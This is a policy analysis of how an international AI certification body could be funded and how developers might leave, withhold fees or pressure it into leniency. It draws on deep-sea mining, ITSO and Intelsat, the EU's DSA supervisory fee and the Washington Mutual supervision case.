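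The relocation was legal: a US subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, while the nodules stayed where they were. The first application for a mining permit, in April 2025, covered about 25,000 square kilometres. A new one in 2026 covered about 65,000, under a process that lets NOAA review exploration and mining together, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. The company kept some contact with the ISA, contributing a decade of biological and geochemical samples to its open database in April 2026.

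The outcome is still uncertain. NOAA found in April 2026 that the mining application met all the legal requirements. In May it certified a separate application to explore a larger area, which allowed an environmental review to start but did not grant a licence, contrary to some headlines. Conservation groups sued on 30 September over NOAA's certification of an exploration application. They claim that the agency withheld the relevant studies from the public, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs.

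On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on its mining permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). It was still waiting more than a year and a half after first applying. This suggests that an outside option can be attractive enough for a company to leave a scheme well before anyone knows whether the option works.

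Other companies are using the same route. Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reports that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early regulatory step in June, and the Center for Biological Diversity says several more applications are pending. The first company to leave probably made leaving easier for the rest, because NOAA now has a working process and staff who have used it.

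A weakness of the US route is that other countries may not accept the metal. Members of the UN treaty are not supposed to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside it. Nobody knows how strictly they would apply this to a shipment of nickel, because commercial mining hasn't started.

The Metals Company had to apply through an American subsidiary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are already American, so if an international AI certifier started without the United States, its largest potential payers wouldn't have to relocate.

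### Trade restrictions as a barrier to exit

Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify countries, so a developer couldn't leave the scheme without relocating, because its national regulator would still oversee it. If it moved to an uncertified country, the proposal's import bans and chip controls could deprive it of both customers and the chips it needs to train its next model.

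How well this works depends on how much of the world market takes part. If the United States stayed out, the participating states would have to refuse any goods made with the help of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which might hurt them as much as it hurt the developers. Trager and colleagues expect the fear of exclusion to bring states in, and members would have to write the bans into their own law, which would make the bans hard to drop quietly. But that condition applies only to states that want the certificate. They also accept that the scheme may have to begin with a small group, which could shut others out of only a small part of the world market.

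Developers could still move easily between certified countries. The IAIO would check only that each country met a minimum standard, so a developer could leave a strict member for a more lenient one without facing a ban. This matters for the budget if governments pay the certifier and recover the money from their domestic developers. A government that wanted to attract AI companies could choose not to recover it.

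The bans would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell that an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that people can reach many models online or download open-source versions, and that using a model takes far less computing power than building one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall it. Chip controls could slow the developer's next model but would do little to stop people using the one already released.

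A trade ban is a reasonable response to a developer that has moved abroad to build something dangerous without supervision, but it is a poor way to collect a debt. Governments are unlikely to block car imports from another country because a developer there owes $40 million, and everyone involved would know this.

### A voluntary badge, and Meta's absence from SAFA

If the certificate is voluntary, a developer that leaves keeps all its markets and loses only the certificate's benefit to its reputation. The US government's voluntary review of new models suggests that this benefit may be small. Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release, but Scripps News reports that the administration has not published which models are eligible or how the review works. Customers who can't find out what the review involved have little reason to prefer a model that went through it. TechCentral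 quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, as saying that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard" and that comparable international bodies worked because there were real penalties for ignoring them.

Meta has been reluctant to join schemes like these. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) describes the White House pressing Meta in June 2026 to join the voluntary review, when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their models. Meta is also absent from SAFA, its rivals' planned standards body, though perhaps not entirely by choice. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays The Information's reporting that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models. These developers could come under its standards later if their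 models became capable enough. The founders had not yet decided the membership rules, so Meta might still join.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped weaken the scheme. According to 李, the government-backed version stalled after he and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. An official body that could keep models off the market would have been much harder for Meta to ignore than an industry group.

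Zuckerberg has argued that companies can act alone, although he was responding to calls for a joint slowdown and not to SAFA. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his reasons, which are that users won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems do. Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. He also supported outside checks, and wanted more evaluators and more varied ones.

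Two weeks later Meta signed the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to work with independent auditors, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). This gives Meta a decent alternative to joining SAFA, since it can choose its own evaluators and tell customers that outsiders have checked its models, without paying for a body that three of its main rivals set up. SAFA membership would be worth the money only if customers trusted SAFA's checks more than the ones Meta had arranged. Meta's position could also change for other reasons. Asianet Newsable reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has since called for urgent progress on safety and doubted that people could control AI systems that improve themselves without limits.

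Meta's absence could raise what the other developers pay. For example, if SAFA spent a hypothetical $200 million a year and its three founders split the bill equally, each would pay $66.7 million. If Meta joined as a fourth equal payer, each would pay $50 million.

### How a voluntary scheme can unravel

The rising bill can also drive out companies that have already joined. Suppose a certifier costs $200 million a year to run and splits this equally among five developers. The most each developer would pay before giving up the certificate is $90 million, $70 million, $55 million, $48 million and $35 million, respectively.

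| Developers still paying | Equal share | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40 million | The developer with the $35 million limit |
| 4 | $50 million | The developer with the $48 million limit |
| 3 | $66.7 million | The developer with the $55 million limit |
| 2 | $100 million | Both of the remaining developers |

Reapportionment divides a departed payer's share among the remaining payers. Each departure therefore raises the price for those who stay, until all five developers have left. Together they would have paid up to $298 million, almost 50% more than the certifier needs. The rule protects the certifier's income only while the remaining payers are willing to pay more.

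Unequal fees would prevent the collapse. If the developer with the lowest limit pays $35 million and the other four pay $41.25 million each, all five stay. Each of the four pays $1.25 million more than an equal share, but $8.75 million less than if the fifth developer left. Income becomes only slightly more concentrated, as the effective number of payers falls from 5 to 4.98.

The certifier doesn't know the developers' limits, and each developer has a reason to understate its own. Suppose every developer but the keenest claimed it could pay at most $35 million. The keenest would then owe $60 million, which is below its limit of $90 million, so the scheme would survive. If the keenest developer also claimed a limit of $35 million, the certifier would be $25 million short.

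The collapse also depends on the certifier's costs staying the same when a developer leaves. If the certifier saved only $8 million by no longer testing the fifth developer's models, the other four would split $192 million and pay $48 million each. That is exactly the next developer's limit, so the scheme would settle at four payers. A certifier that spends most of its money on testing would probably save more than $8 million. One that mostly writes standards and qualifies auditors, as SAFA might, would have a much smaller budget but would save almost nothing, so its scheme would be more likely to collapse if fees came close to what members were willing to pay.

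Limits like these are far too low for a certificate that a developer needs to enter a market. If a fifth of the invented developer's revenue depended on the certificate, that would be $13 billion a year. An equal share of the certifier's budget, $40 million, would be 0.3% of that, and the entire budget would be 1.5%. No large developer would leave such a scheme over the fee at any stage in the table. The unravelling example is therefore mostly a warning about voluntary schemes, where the certificate might bring in little extra business.

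Even a required certificate could be too expensive for a developer with few sales in the markets that require it. A Chinese company that sells mostly at home might earn $30 million a year in Europe, and it would stop selling there rather than pay $40 million for a certificate. If it had published its model's weights, Europeans could keep using the model, but the certifier would lose both the fee and the chance to test later versions.

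The objection also considers only the fee. A developer may fear that the certifier will reject its next model, leak its methods or delay its release while a rival's goes ahead. These fears could make the certificate worth much less to the developer than the market is, and a lower fee would not help. But a developer that can't give up the market will probably stay in the scheme and fight the certifier from inside, for example by withholding its fee.

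## Refusing, delaying or contesting payment

A developer that refuses to pay, unlike one that leaves the scheme, tries to keep its certificate or the market access it brings. It can ignore the invoice, pay months late, or pay and then sue to get the money back.

In the five-company example, the largest payer owes $60 million of a $200 million budget. If it doesn't pay, the certifier has 30% less money but still has to check the same models, whereas it would have less work if the company left. If the company pays and sues, the certifier can carry on for now, but a court could order it to return money it has already spent.

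A developer that disputes such a small fee probably has another grievance. It may dislike one of the certifier's decisions, object that a rival pays less, or worry that other governments will copy the fee if it pays without complaint.

### Who owes the money

If the developer and the certifier sign a contract, the developer owes the money and the certifier can sue for it. The contract would probably require arbitration by private judges whom the two sides choose, since neither would want to depend on the other's local courts. Courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards, so the certifier could collect in most places where the developer has assets. It would need to check which company signs, though, because an award against a subsidiary with no assets is worth nothing.

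States usually grant international organisations immunity from lawsuits in national courts so that no single country's judges can control them. Immunity would protect the certifier if a developer tried to sue it over a slow or careless review. But a developer that can't sue may decide that withholding the fee is the only way to protest, so immunity could lead to more unpaid bills unless the contract gives the developer another way to complain.

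The certifier could still go to court, but an international organisation that sues generally loses its immunity against counterclaims from the same dispute. If a one-month delay costs the developer 10% of a month's revenue, or $542 million, a certifier that sued for $60 million could face a counterclaim nine times as large, so it would want the contract to limit its liability. Immunity has also been weaker in the United States since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, which left many international organisations there with only the immunity that foreign governments have. That immunity has an exception for commercial activity, which might well include selling audits.

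Under a levy that member states collect and pass on, the developer owes the money to each state under that state's own law, much as it owes tax. The state can sue or use the powers of its tax authority, and the developer can contest the bill in that state's courts. The certifier isn't a party to these cases, and the levy could be upheld in some member states and struck down in others. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's taxes, so a state can collect little from a developer with no assets there, although it could stop the developer from selling there.

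The treaty would have to specify whether each state owes the certifier what it collected or what it should have collected. If states owe only what they collected, the certifier loses money whenever a developer refuses to pay. Otherwise the national treasury does. The certifier's immunity matters less here, because a developer disputing its bill would sue the state. A certifier in a dispute with the state would have little choice but to use the treaty's own dispute procedure, since states are also immune from most lawsuits.

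Under a state assessment, the government owes the certifier a fixed sum whether or not it recovers any of the money from its developers. This protects the certifier well against a developer's refusal to pay but leaves it exposed to a refusal by the government. If the three largest payers in the example were American and the other two came from two other countries, the United States would owe 75% of the budget, or $150 million, and the effective number of payers would fall from 4.4 to 1.7. The certifier couldn't sue for the money in an American court and would have to rely on penalties such as suspending the country's vote, as the United Nations did with Lebanon in 2023, according to Curl.

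### ITSO's agreement with Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO) shows what can go wrong with a contract. Intelsat began as an intergovernmental organisation providing satellite communications worldwide. In 2001 its commercial business went to a private company, while the intergovernmental part carried on as ITSO (ITSO, *Chairman Document Combining all TORS*, 2026). ITSO's main purpose is to ensure that the company meets certain public commitments, such as offering all countries access without discrimination (ITSO, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*). It does this through a contract called the Public Services Agreement, under which the company also funds ITSO.

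The contract fixed the amount only for an initial period. After that, ITSO's Director General and Intelsat's chief executive had to negotiate the funding in good faith, based on what ITSO had spent during that period. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), the Director General says that Intelsat refused to use this formula and chose a much lower sum, which was also below the budget that ITSO's member states had approved. The Director General calls the room for negotiation ITSO's main vulnerability. This is only the creditor's account, and Intelsat might say that the budget was too high. Either way, a duty to negotiate in good faith would have been hard to enforce, because an arbitrator can more easily decide whether Intelsat negotiated honestly than how much it should have agreed to pay.

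The dispute became more serious when Intelsat went bankrupt. According to ITSO, its member states expected that the organization might have to enter a "Residual State of Operations" from September 2020 if Intelsat didn't pay. The member states asked the United States and Britain, the governments responsible for registering Intelsat's radio frequencies, to approve a condition that the company settle its arrears before signing a new agreement.

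This request had some force because of a treaty amendment that took effect in January 2017. According to ITSO, if the company gives up its frequencies, misuses them or declares bankruptcy, the two governments may let only companies that have signed a public services agreement use the frequencies. Underpaying ITSO doesn't trigger this restriction, so ITSO had more leverage over a bankrupt company than over a solvent one that paid too little, and even in a bankruptcy the two governments had to act on its behalf.

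ITSO survived, and ITSO (2026) now describes its job as overseeing SES, another satellite company. It doesn't seem to have found a replacement funder. Twenty-five years after the split, the terms of its working group still include finding ways to make the company provide the minimum funding ITSO needs.

An AI certifier could avoid much of this with a contract that continues last year's fee, adjusted for inflation, until both sides agree on a new one. A developer would then gain nothing by dragging out the negotiations. Without that clause, a developer that owes $40 million a year and offers $15 million saves about $2 million for every month of talks, as long as the certifier accepts the lower payments in the meantime.

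### The EU's fee on very large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises the online platforms and search engines with the largest audiences in the EU, which numbered 24 by December 2025. It bills the companies directly for the cost of supervision, without a contract and without going through member states. Several of these companies, including Google and Meta, would probably also be among an AI certifier's largest payers, so their behaviour is better evidence than most of how the certifier's payers might act.

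Under the *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), the European Commission estimates next year's supervision costs and divides them among the services by number of users, adjusting for any it supervised for only part of the year. It then caps each company's total at 0.05% of its corporate group's worldwide net income in the previous year. Companies below their caps cover the amounts that the cap removes from other companies' bills, and the Commission repeats this step until it has allocated the full cost. A company that made a loss pays nothing because its cap is zero.

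Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervision costs €50 million and four companies have equal numbers of users, so each would owe €12.5 million. Each company's fee is capped at 0.05% of its earnings. A earns €80 billion, B earns €20 billion, C earns €10 billion and D loses money, so B pays only €10 million, C €5 million and D nothing. A covers the missing €22.5 million and pays €35 million, which is 70% of the bill, although it has only a quarter of the users. If A had earned only €60 billion, the four caps would have added up to €45 million, and nobody would have owed the last €5 million.

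Actual payments were also lopsided. The Verge's *Meta and TikTok challenge fees paid to fund EU's new DSA* cites Bloomberg figures showing that in the first year Alphabet paid €22.1 million, Meta €11 million and TikTok €3.9 million, while Amazon and X probably paid nothing. These three companies supplied about 82% of the €45.2 million total, and the effective number of payers was at most 3.3. Meta objected that loss-making companies paid nothing, while TikTok said that the Commission had relied on flawed estimates of its user numbers. Snapchat also paid virtually nothing, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*.

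This cap would not work for an AI certifier, because raising $200 million at 0.05% of net income would require the payers to have combined profits of at least $400 billion. The Commission justifies the cap as a measure of what a company can afford, but a lab that is losing money may still be able to raise billions from investors.

Every company that owed the fee paid it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) covers the first year, and its 2025 and 2026 reports of the same title cover the next two.

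| Year of the fee | Amount levied | Late payments | Lawsuits pending when the Commission reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €45.2 million | None | 2 |
| 2024 | €58.2 million | Meta, by eight days | 5 |
| 2025 | €54.8 million | None | 11 |

Meta paid interest on its late payment, and the Commission never had to start recovery proceedings against anyone. The pornography site Stripchat lost its designation as a very large platform in 2025, but the Commission still charged it for that year, and Stripchat is now suing over the bill.

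Meta and TikTok won their first cases on 10 September 2025, though on a technical point. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could count every platform's users by one method, with data from two outside firms, because each platform's size relative to the others mattered and the companies had counted in different ways. But the Commission had put this method in an annex to each bill. The court held that it belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the Commission must discuss with national experts and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives the same reason for annulling Meta's bill.

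The court annulled TikTok's bill on this ground alone and didn't rule on its other arguments, including its challenge to the rules on the profit cap. It ordered the Commission to pay TikTok's legal costs but didn't make it return the fee. TikTok had argued that annulling the bill would do the Commission no serious harm. The judges answered that TikTok still owed a fee in principle, and that immediate refunds to it and to other companies with similar cases could leave the Commission without the money to do its job. They kept the annulled bill in force until the Commission replaced it, for no more than 12 months after the judgment became final.

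An AI certifier shouldn't count on the same treatment. The EU's judges applied a treaty that lets them keep an annulled decision in force to preserve continuity in EU policy. A national court hearing a case about an international levy might lack that power or choose not to use it. If the largest payer in the example contested three years of fees and won, the certifier would owe it $180 million, or 90% of a year's budget.

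The Commission first called the ruling a "purely formal correction" and said it had 12 months to adopt the missing act, according to UNN's *Meta and TikTok achieved a review of EU supervisory fees in court*, which cites Reuters. On 20 November 2025 it appealed against the Meta judgment instead (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*), and the TikTok judgment is under appeal too. The 12 months start only when a judgment is final, so the appeals also postponed that deadline. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had made the new counting method a lower priority.

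Lawsuits have multiplied, with Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat all contesting their 2025 supervisory fees. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee published in EU* (2026), the companies dispute both the user counts and the use of group-wide profit. The Commission may be less willing to introduce more such fees, since in 2025 it had no plans for one under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms (PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*).

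The EU's experience is fairly encouraging about refusal to pay and less so about litigation. The companies could afford to pay first and sue later, and they had good reason to, because the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the wider law and none of them wanted to leave the EU market. A treaty body with no power to fine would be in a weaker position. The lawsuits show that companies will spend years in court over sums that are tiny to them. Meta filed its first case in February 2024 and waited 19 months for a judgment. If the largest payer in the example had withheld its fee for that long, the certifier would have been short $95 million before any appeal.

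### Whether to suspend the certificate

The most powerful way to collect an unpaid fee would be to suspend the developer's certificate. Suppose again that a fifth of the largest payer's $65 billion annual revenue depends on the certificate. Suspension would cost it about $36 million a day in revenue, which would exceed the $60 million it owes in less than two days.

Withdrawing a model's certification over an unpaid fee would mostly harm people other than the developer. A hospital that uses the model would have to switch off something that works and has passed every safety test, and might replace it with a worse model or nothing. Governments that use the model would call the certifier the same day to object. Knowing this, the developer might reasonably conclude that the certifier would never withdraw certification.

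Suspending a certificate over unpaid fees would also make certification less informative. A buyer couldn't tell from the suspension alone whether the certifier had found a dangerous flaw or hadn't been paid. After a few suspensions over money, buyers might react more slowly to one over safety. The certifier could publish its reasons, but many customers would only see that the model's status had changed.

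If the certifier doesn't suspend the non-paying developer's certificate, the other developers learn that they can keep theirs without paying. Under a reapportionment rule, the other four would also have to cover the missing $60 million, which would raise their bills by 43%. At least one of them would probably stop paying rather than fund a rival's certificate.

The threat of suspension can deter a developer from withholding payment even if suspension isn't certain. Assume that a developer that withholds $60 million either keeps the money or is suspended and then pays in full. A week's suspension would cost it about $250 million in sales, so withholding makes sense only if it thinks the chance of suspension is below about 19%. For a month's suspension, which would cost $1.1 billion, the threshold is about 5%. These thresholds ignore damage to the developer's reputation, so the real ones are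 probably lower. But if the certifier's member states depend on the model, the chance of suspension may not reach even 5%.

A better option is to keep existing certificates valid and stop reviewing the developer's new models until it pays. Nobody loses a model they already use, while each month of delay to a new one costs the developer between $54 million and $542 million under the earlier assumptions. ITSO's members tried something similar when they wanted Intelsat to pay its arrears before it got a new agreement. The certifier would have to exempt updates that fix safety problems, or people would be left using the less safe version.

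Refusing to test a developer's models until it pays only works if the developer can't legally release a model without a certificate. In a voluntary scheme, it would release the new model untested, which is what the certifier exists to prevent. A voluntary certifier that refused to test a powerful model over an unpaid invoice would rightly look foolish.

The penalty for not paying should probably be automatic. For example, reviews could stop when a bill is 90 days overdue. If the certifier's board decided each case, the developer would lobby the board members or their governments. But an automatic penalty gives the certifier a lot of power over a developer that it has billed wrongly. The EU's approach handles this reasonably well, since a company that disputes a bill still pays on time and an independent court decides whether the bill was right. The certifier would also need some discretion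 for developers that are unable, rather than unwilling, to pay. According to Curl, CERN, the European physics laboratory, suspended Greece's membership fees during the country's debt crisis and let it remain a member.

### Interest, votes and publicity

Interest is the mildest penalty. The EU charges late payers 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's refinancing rate. If that rate were 2%, a developer that paid $60 million one year late would owe an extra $3.3 million, about what the example developer earns in half an hour. Paying eight days late would add about $72,000. Interest compensates the certifier but hardly deters a large company. A struggling start-up that borrows at 10% would save money by paying late.

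The damage from late payment depends mostly on when the bills fall due. If all five developers owe their annual fees on 1 January and one does not pay, the $140 million from the other four would cover the certifier's spending until about mid-September. With quarterly bills, the certifier would be $15 million short by the end of March. The EU collects each year's fee by the end of the previous year, so it finds out about a refusal before it has to pay any salaries from that fee.

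Loss of votes works as a penalty only against members that have a vote and value it. It might influence a government under a state assessment, or a company in an industry-run body like SAFA. Under other arrangements, a developer shouldn't have a vote on its own certifier. Curl lists other privileges that an AI organisation could withhold, including scientific reports, access to meetings, emergency help and computing resources. A government without its own AI institute might miss these badly, but a frontier developer wouldn't.

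Publishing a list of unpaid bills costs almost nothing, and the certifier doesn't need anyone's permission to do it. EU rules require the Commission to report late payments, so it is public that Meta paid its 2024 fee eight days late. All the companies paid on time the following year, but that is much too little evidence to show that publicity worked, especially since an eight-day delay looks more like an administrative slip than a protest. Publicity would matter more to a company that sells to governments or is about to list its shares. It could also backfire, because every other payer would see that someone is getting away with not paying.

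Collection by the developer's home state would be far more effective than any of these, because that government can seize assets, refuse contracts and sue the company in its own courts. It would also be the least reliable, since the certifier can't make the government collect.

### When the home government supports the refusal

A developer is more likely to refuse to pay if it expects its government to protect it. The US response to an EU fine on X shows how far a government may go to protect a company. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules under the Digital Services Act. The US government called this censorship and banned one of the architects of the EU's digital laws and several other Europeans from entering the country, according to *EU-Kommission*, published by the German news site inSüdthüringen. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said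 he was willing to ban more people if Europe didn't change course.

This was a reaction to a fine, not to the supervisory fee. The companies that owed the fee paid it on time that month, and the American ones that objected sued in EU courts. The reaction is therefore weak evidence that Washington would back a refusal to pay a routine bill. A government is more likely to get involved over a penalty, or over a certifier's decision to keep an American model off the market, than over a $40 million fee. But once it is involved, the fee is easy to withhold. A politician could call it a foreign tax on American companies, and stopping it would hurt the certifier but not the United States.

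Entry bans could do more damage to an AI certifier than to the Commission. Much of its work might require staff to visit developers in California, inspect their security and test unreleased models on their premises. If the United States barred those staff, the inspections would stop even if the developers had paid every invoice. A treaty could oblige the United States to admit them, but only if it joined.

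A hostile home government's options also depend on who owes the debt. If its companies owe fees under contracts, it could press them not to renew, or use sanctions to forbid payments to the certifier. If they owe a levy, it could quietly tell its tax authority not to collect. If the government itself owes an assessment, it could decide not to pay, and in the example that single decision would remove $150 million of the $200 million budget. If the United States never joined, there would be no American levy or assessment, and the certifier could charge American developers only through contracts or through the countries where they sell.

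Charging by place of sale would reduce a home government's leverage even if the United States joined. If states divided the assessment according to where developers earn their revenue, and 40% of that revenue came from American customers, the United States would owe $80 million instead of $150 million. Washington could still withhold its share, but the other $120 million would come mostly from governments whose own companies have little to gain from a refusal. Those governments would still have to decide how much American anger they could tolerate.

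## Implicit threats and anticipatory leniency

A developer can influence a certifier without leaving the scheme or missing a payment. Suppose a certifier's director has to decide whether to delay a model by a month, knowing that its developer supplies $60 million of the certifier's $200 million budget. She approves the model with a few recommendations. If asked later, she'll say that the evidence was mixed, and that may well be true.

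### Telling influence from honest agreement

A developer makes an open threat when it tells the certifier that it will stop paying unless a decision changes. In an implicit threat, the developer states no demand, but the certifier is influenced by knowing that it could lose the funding. The developer might still hint at this, for example by mentioning at a budget meeting that it is reviewing its outside memberships. In anticipatory leniency, the certifier's staff soften a decision because they fear losing the income, without any contact from the developer, which may never find out.

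Staff may also make a lenient decision because the evidence supports it. The published result would look the same in every case, so an investigator would need other evidence to tell why staff made the decision.

Open threats are easiest to prove, because somebody has to say or write them. For an implicit threat, the best evidence is probably timing. An investigator would want to know who met whom between the draft and final decisions, and whether the same people were negotiating next year's fee. A decision that softened after such a meeting might still be honest if the developer brought new test results, but then the results should be in the file.

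Anticipatory leniency involves no communication with the developer. Internal emails might mention money when discussing a decision, but careful people don't write such emails, and many wouldn't admit the motive even to themselves. The other evidence is a pattern of treating similar models differently depending on how much their developers pay. A certifier could check for this by having a second team assess the same file with the developer's name removed. This check would be imperfect for AI because an experienced tester can often recognise a model from its answers.

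With so few developers, a statistical test for leniency toward the largest payer would take years. Suppose a certifier reviews 20 equally risky models a year, six from its largest payer, and imposes conditions on a quarter of that developer's models but half of the others. It would take about seven years of reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, and by then the models, the tests and most of the staff would have changed.

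### Why dependence might lead to leniency

The certifier's staff have a reason to be lenient with a large payer, even if nobody asks them to, if four conditions hold: the certifier needs the payer's money, the payer can leave, strict decisions make the payer more likely to leave, and the staff know this.

In the five-company example, the certifier needs the largest payer's fee because it covers the salaries of 200 people. It would need that fee much less if other payers or governments had to make up any shortfall. Whether the payer can leave depends mostly on whether it needs the certificate to sell its models.

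The link between strictness and leaving is harder to establish. A developer might leave because of a merger or a change of strategy. It might also prefer a strict certifier, particularly if it wants a certificate that will impress a court or a cautious customer. But under the earlier assumptions, a one-month delay costs the largest payer between $54 million and $542 million, so in a voluntary scheme a strict review could easily matter more to it than the fee.

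Worrying that a developer might leave is enough to make the director lenient, even if she doesn't know how likely that is. If she worries too much, she'll have little evidence to correct her, because exits will be rare and every developer has a reason to seem closer to leaving than it is.

The last premise applies to some staff much more than others. A biologist who tests whether a model can help make a weapon may not know how much each developer pays, but the director who signs the budget does. If money is influencing the certifier, its technical findings will therefore probably stay fairly frank while the consequences it imposes become milder. A certifier that writes alarming reports and then does nothing about them fits the argument better than one that never finds a problem.

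None of this shows that the staff will be lenient, because they also have reasons to be strict, including the risk of getting caught.

### When leniency pays

Being strict with a developer that supplies a share s of the certifier's budget increases the developer's chance of leaving by q, so strictness costs the certifier q × s of its budget on average. Being lenient carries a chance r that somebody exposes the leniency and the certificate becomes worthless, which would cost the certifier its whole budget. A certifier that cares only about its budget would therefore be lenient only if q × s is greater than r.

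If strictness adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a payer providing 30% of the budget leaves, leniency makes financial sense only if the chance of exposure is below 3%. For a payer providing 5%, the threshold is 0.5%. The thresholds don't depend on the size of the budget, so they are the same at $20 million and $200 million.

The table shows the chance of exposure below which leniency pays.

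| Added chance of exit (q) | Payer's share 5% | 15% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9% | 18% |

Nobody can measure q or r precisely, so the test is mostly useful for seeing which changes in a certifier's situation would matter. Savings matter, for instance, because s should be the share of its budget that the certifier would lose after subtracting them. If a certifier with a $200 million budget loses $60 million when its largest payer leaves but saves $20 million on testing, s is 20% instead of 30%.

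In a voluntary scheme, s can also be much larger than the payer's own share of the budget. In the earlier example of five equal payers, the first to leave paid only 20% of the budget, but the others followed one by one until the certifier had lost all of it. With s at 100% and q at 10%, leniency protects the budget better than strictness unless the chance of exposure is at least 10%. A certifier in that position has the most reason to please the payer that values the certificate least.

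Exposure also might not make the certificate worthless. If exposure cost the certifier half its income, the threshold for a payer with a 30% share would double to 6%.

The test treats the certifier as one decision maker who cares equally about this year and ten years from now. But a developer could leave within months, while a lenient decision might take years to become public. A director who expects to leave in three years has little personal reason to fear a scandal in eight, even if the certifier would lose everything.

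Repeated leniency is riskier than the test suggests, because one exposure is enough to ruin the certificate. If a certifier makes ten lenient decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is almost 10%.

The test also leaves out the harm that certification is supposed to prevent. If a lenient decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, its expected cost is $10 million. That is more than the $6 million the certifier expects to lose by being strict with its largest payer, but other people would bear nearly all of the $10 million.

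### Reasons to stay strict

Rival developers will watch how the certifier treats each of them. They are well placed to notice favouritism because they know what such models can do and can test a competitor's model as soon as it is on sale. If the certifier delayed Anthropic's model by a month for a fix but passed Google's model without the same fix, Anthropic would complain. This scrutiny should raise r, but mostly for unequal treatment. If the certifier is equally lenient with everyone, no developer has much reason to object, and a developer that spots a favour to a rival may ask for the same.

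In a voluntary scheme, a certifier that thinks ahead has good reason to protect its reputation, because developers won't pay for a certificate that customers have stopped caring about. This incentive is weaker where the law requires a certificate, since developers would have to keep paying for one that nobody believed in until the legislature acted, which could take years. A legal requirement therefore lowers both q and r, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

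Staff also have professional reasons to be strict. Many professional AI testers probably do the work because they worry about the risks, and other experts would think less of them if they approved a dangerous model. But their financial and career interests can also encourage leniency. Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that assessors who come from AI companies may still own shares in them, and that some may later take jobs at companies they have assessed.

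### Washington Mutual and its supervisor

Washington Mutual (WaMu) collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. It was a thrift, a type of bank that must do mostly mortgage lending. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised.

WaMu was the largest of them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) reports that it paid OTS at least $30 million a year in fees between 2003 and 2008, or 12–15% of OTS's revenue. This implies annual revenue of roughly $200 million to $250 million, about the same as the invented certifier's. WaMu's share was also within the 15% limit that auditors apply to their clients.

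Examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) recorded over 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008. They found weak lending standards, poor property appraisals and high error rates, and told the bank to fix them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found through interviews that OTS officials had not discussed enforcement action, even internally, before 2008. The two actions OTS took that year were informal and confidential.

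Loan officers' pay at WaMu shows how a finding could lead to no change. In 2004, OTS saw that WaMu paid loan officers for volume and speed but not for loan quality, and recommended a change. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) reports that OTS closed the matter when WaMu promised to redesign the system. The next year, OTS found that the bank hadn't done so and asked again. WaMu still had not fixed the system in 2008, when its own staff blamed it for fraud at one of the bank's busiest loan offices.

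OTS normally used its own records to track whether a thrift had corrected its problems, but for WaMu it relied on the bank's internal system. In 2006 WaMu also persuaded OTS to downgrade a "criticism", the most serious of its three grades of finding, to a "recommendation". An AI certifier could be lenient with a developer in similar ways without ever passing a model that should have failed.

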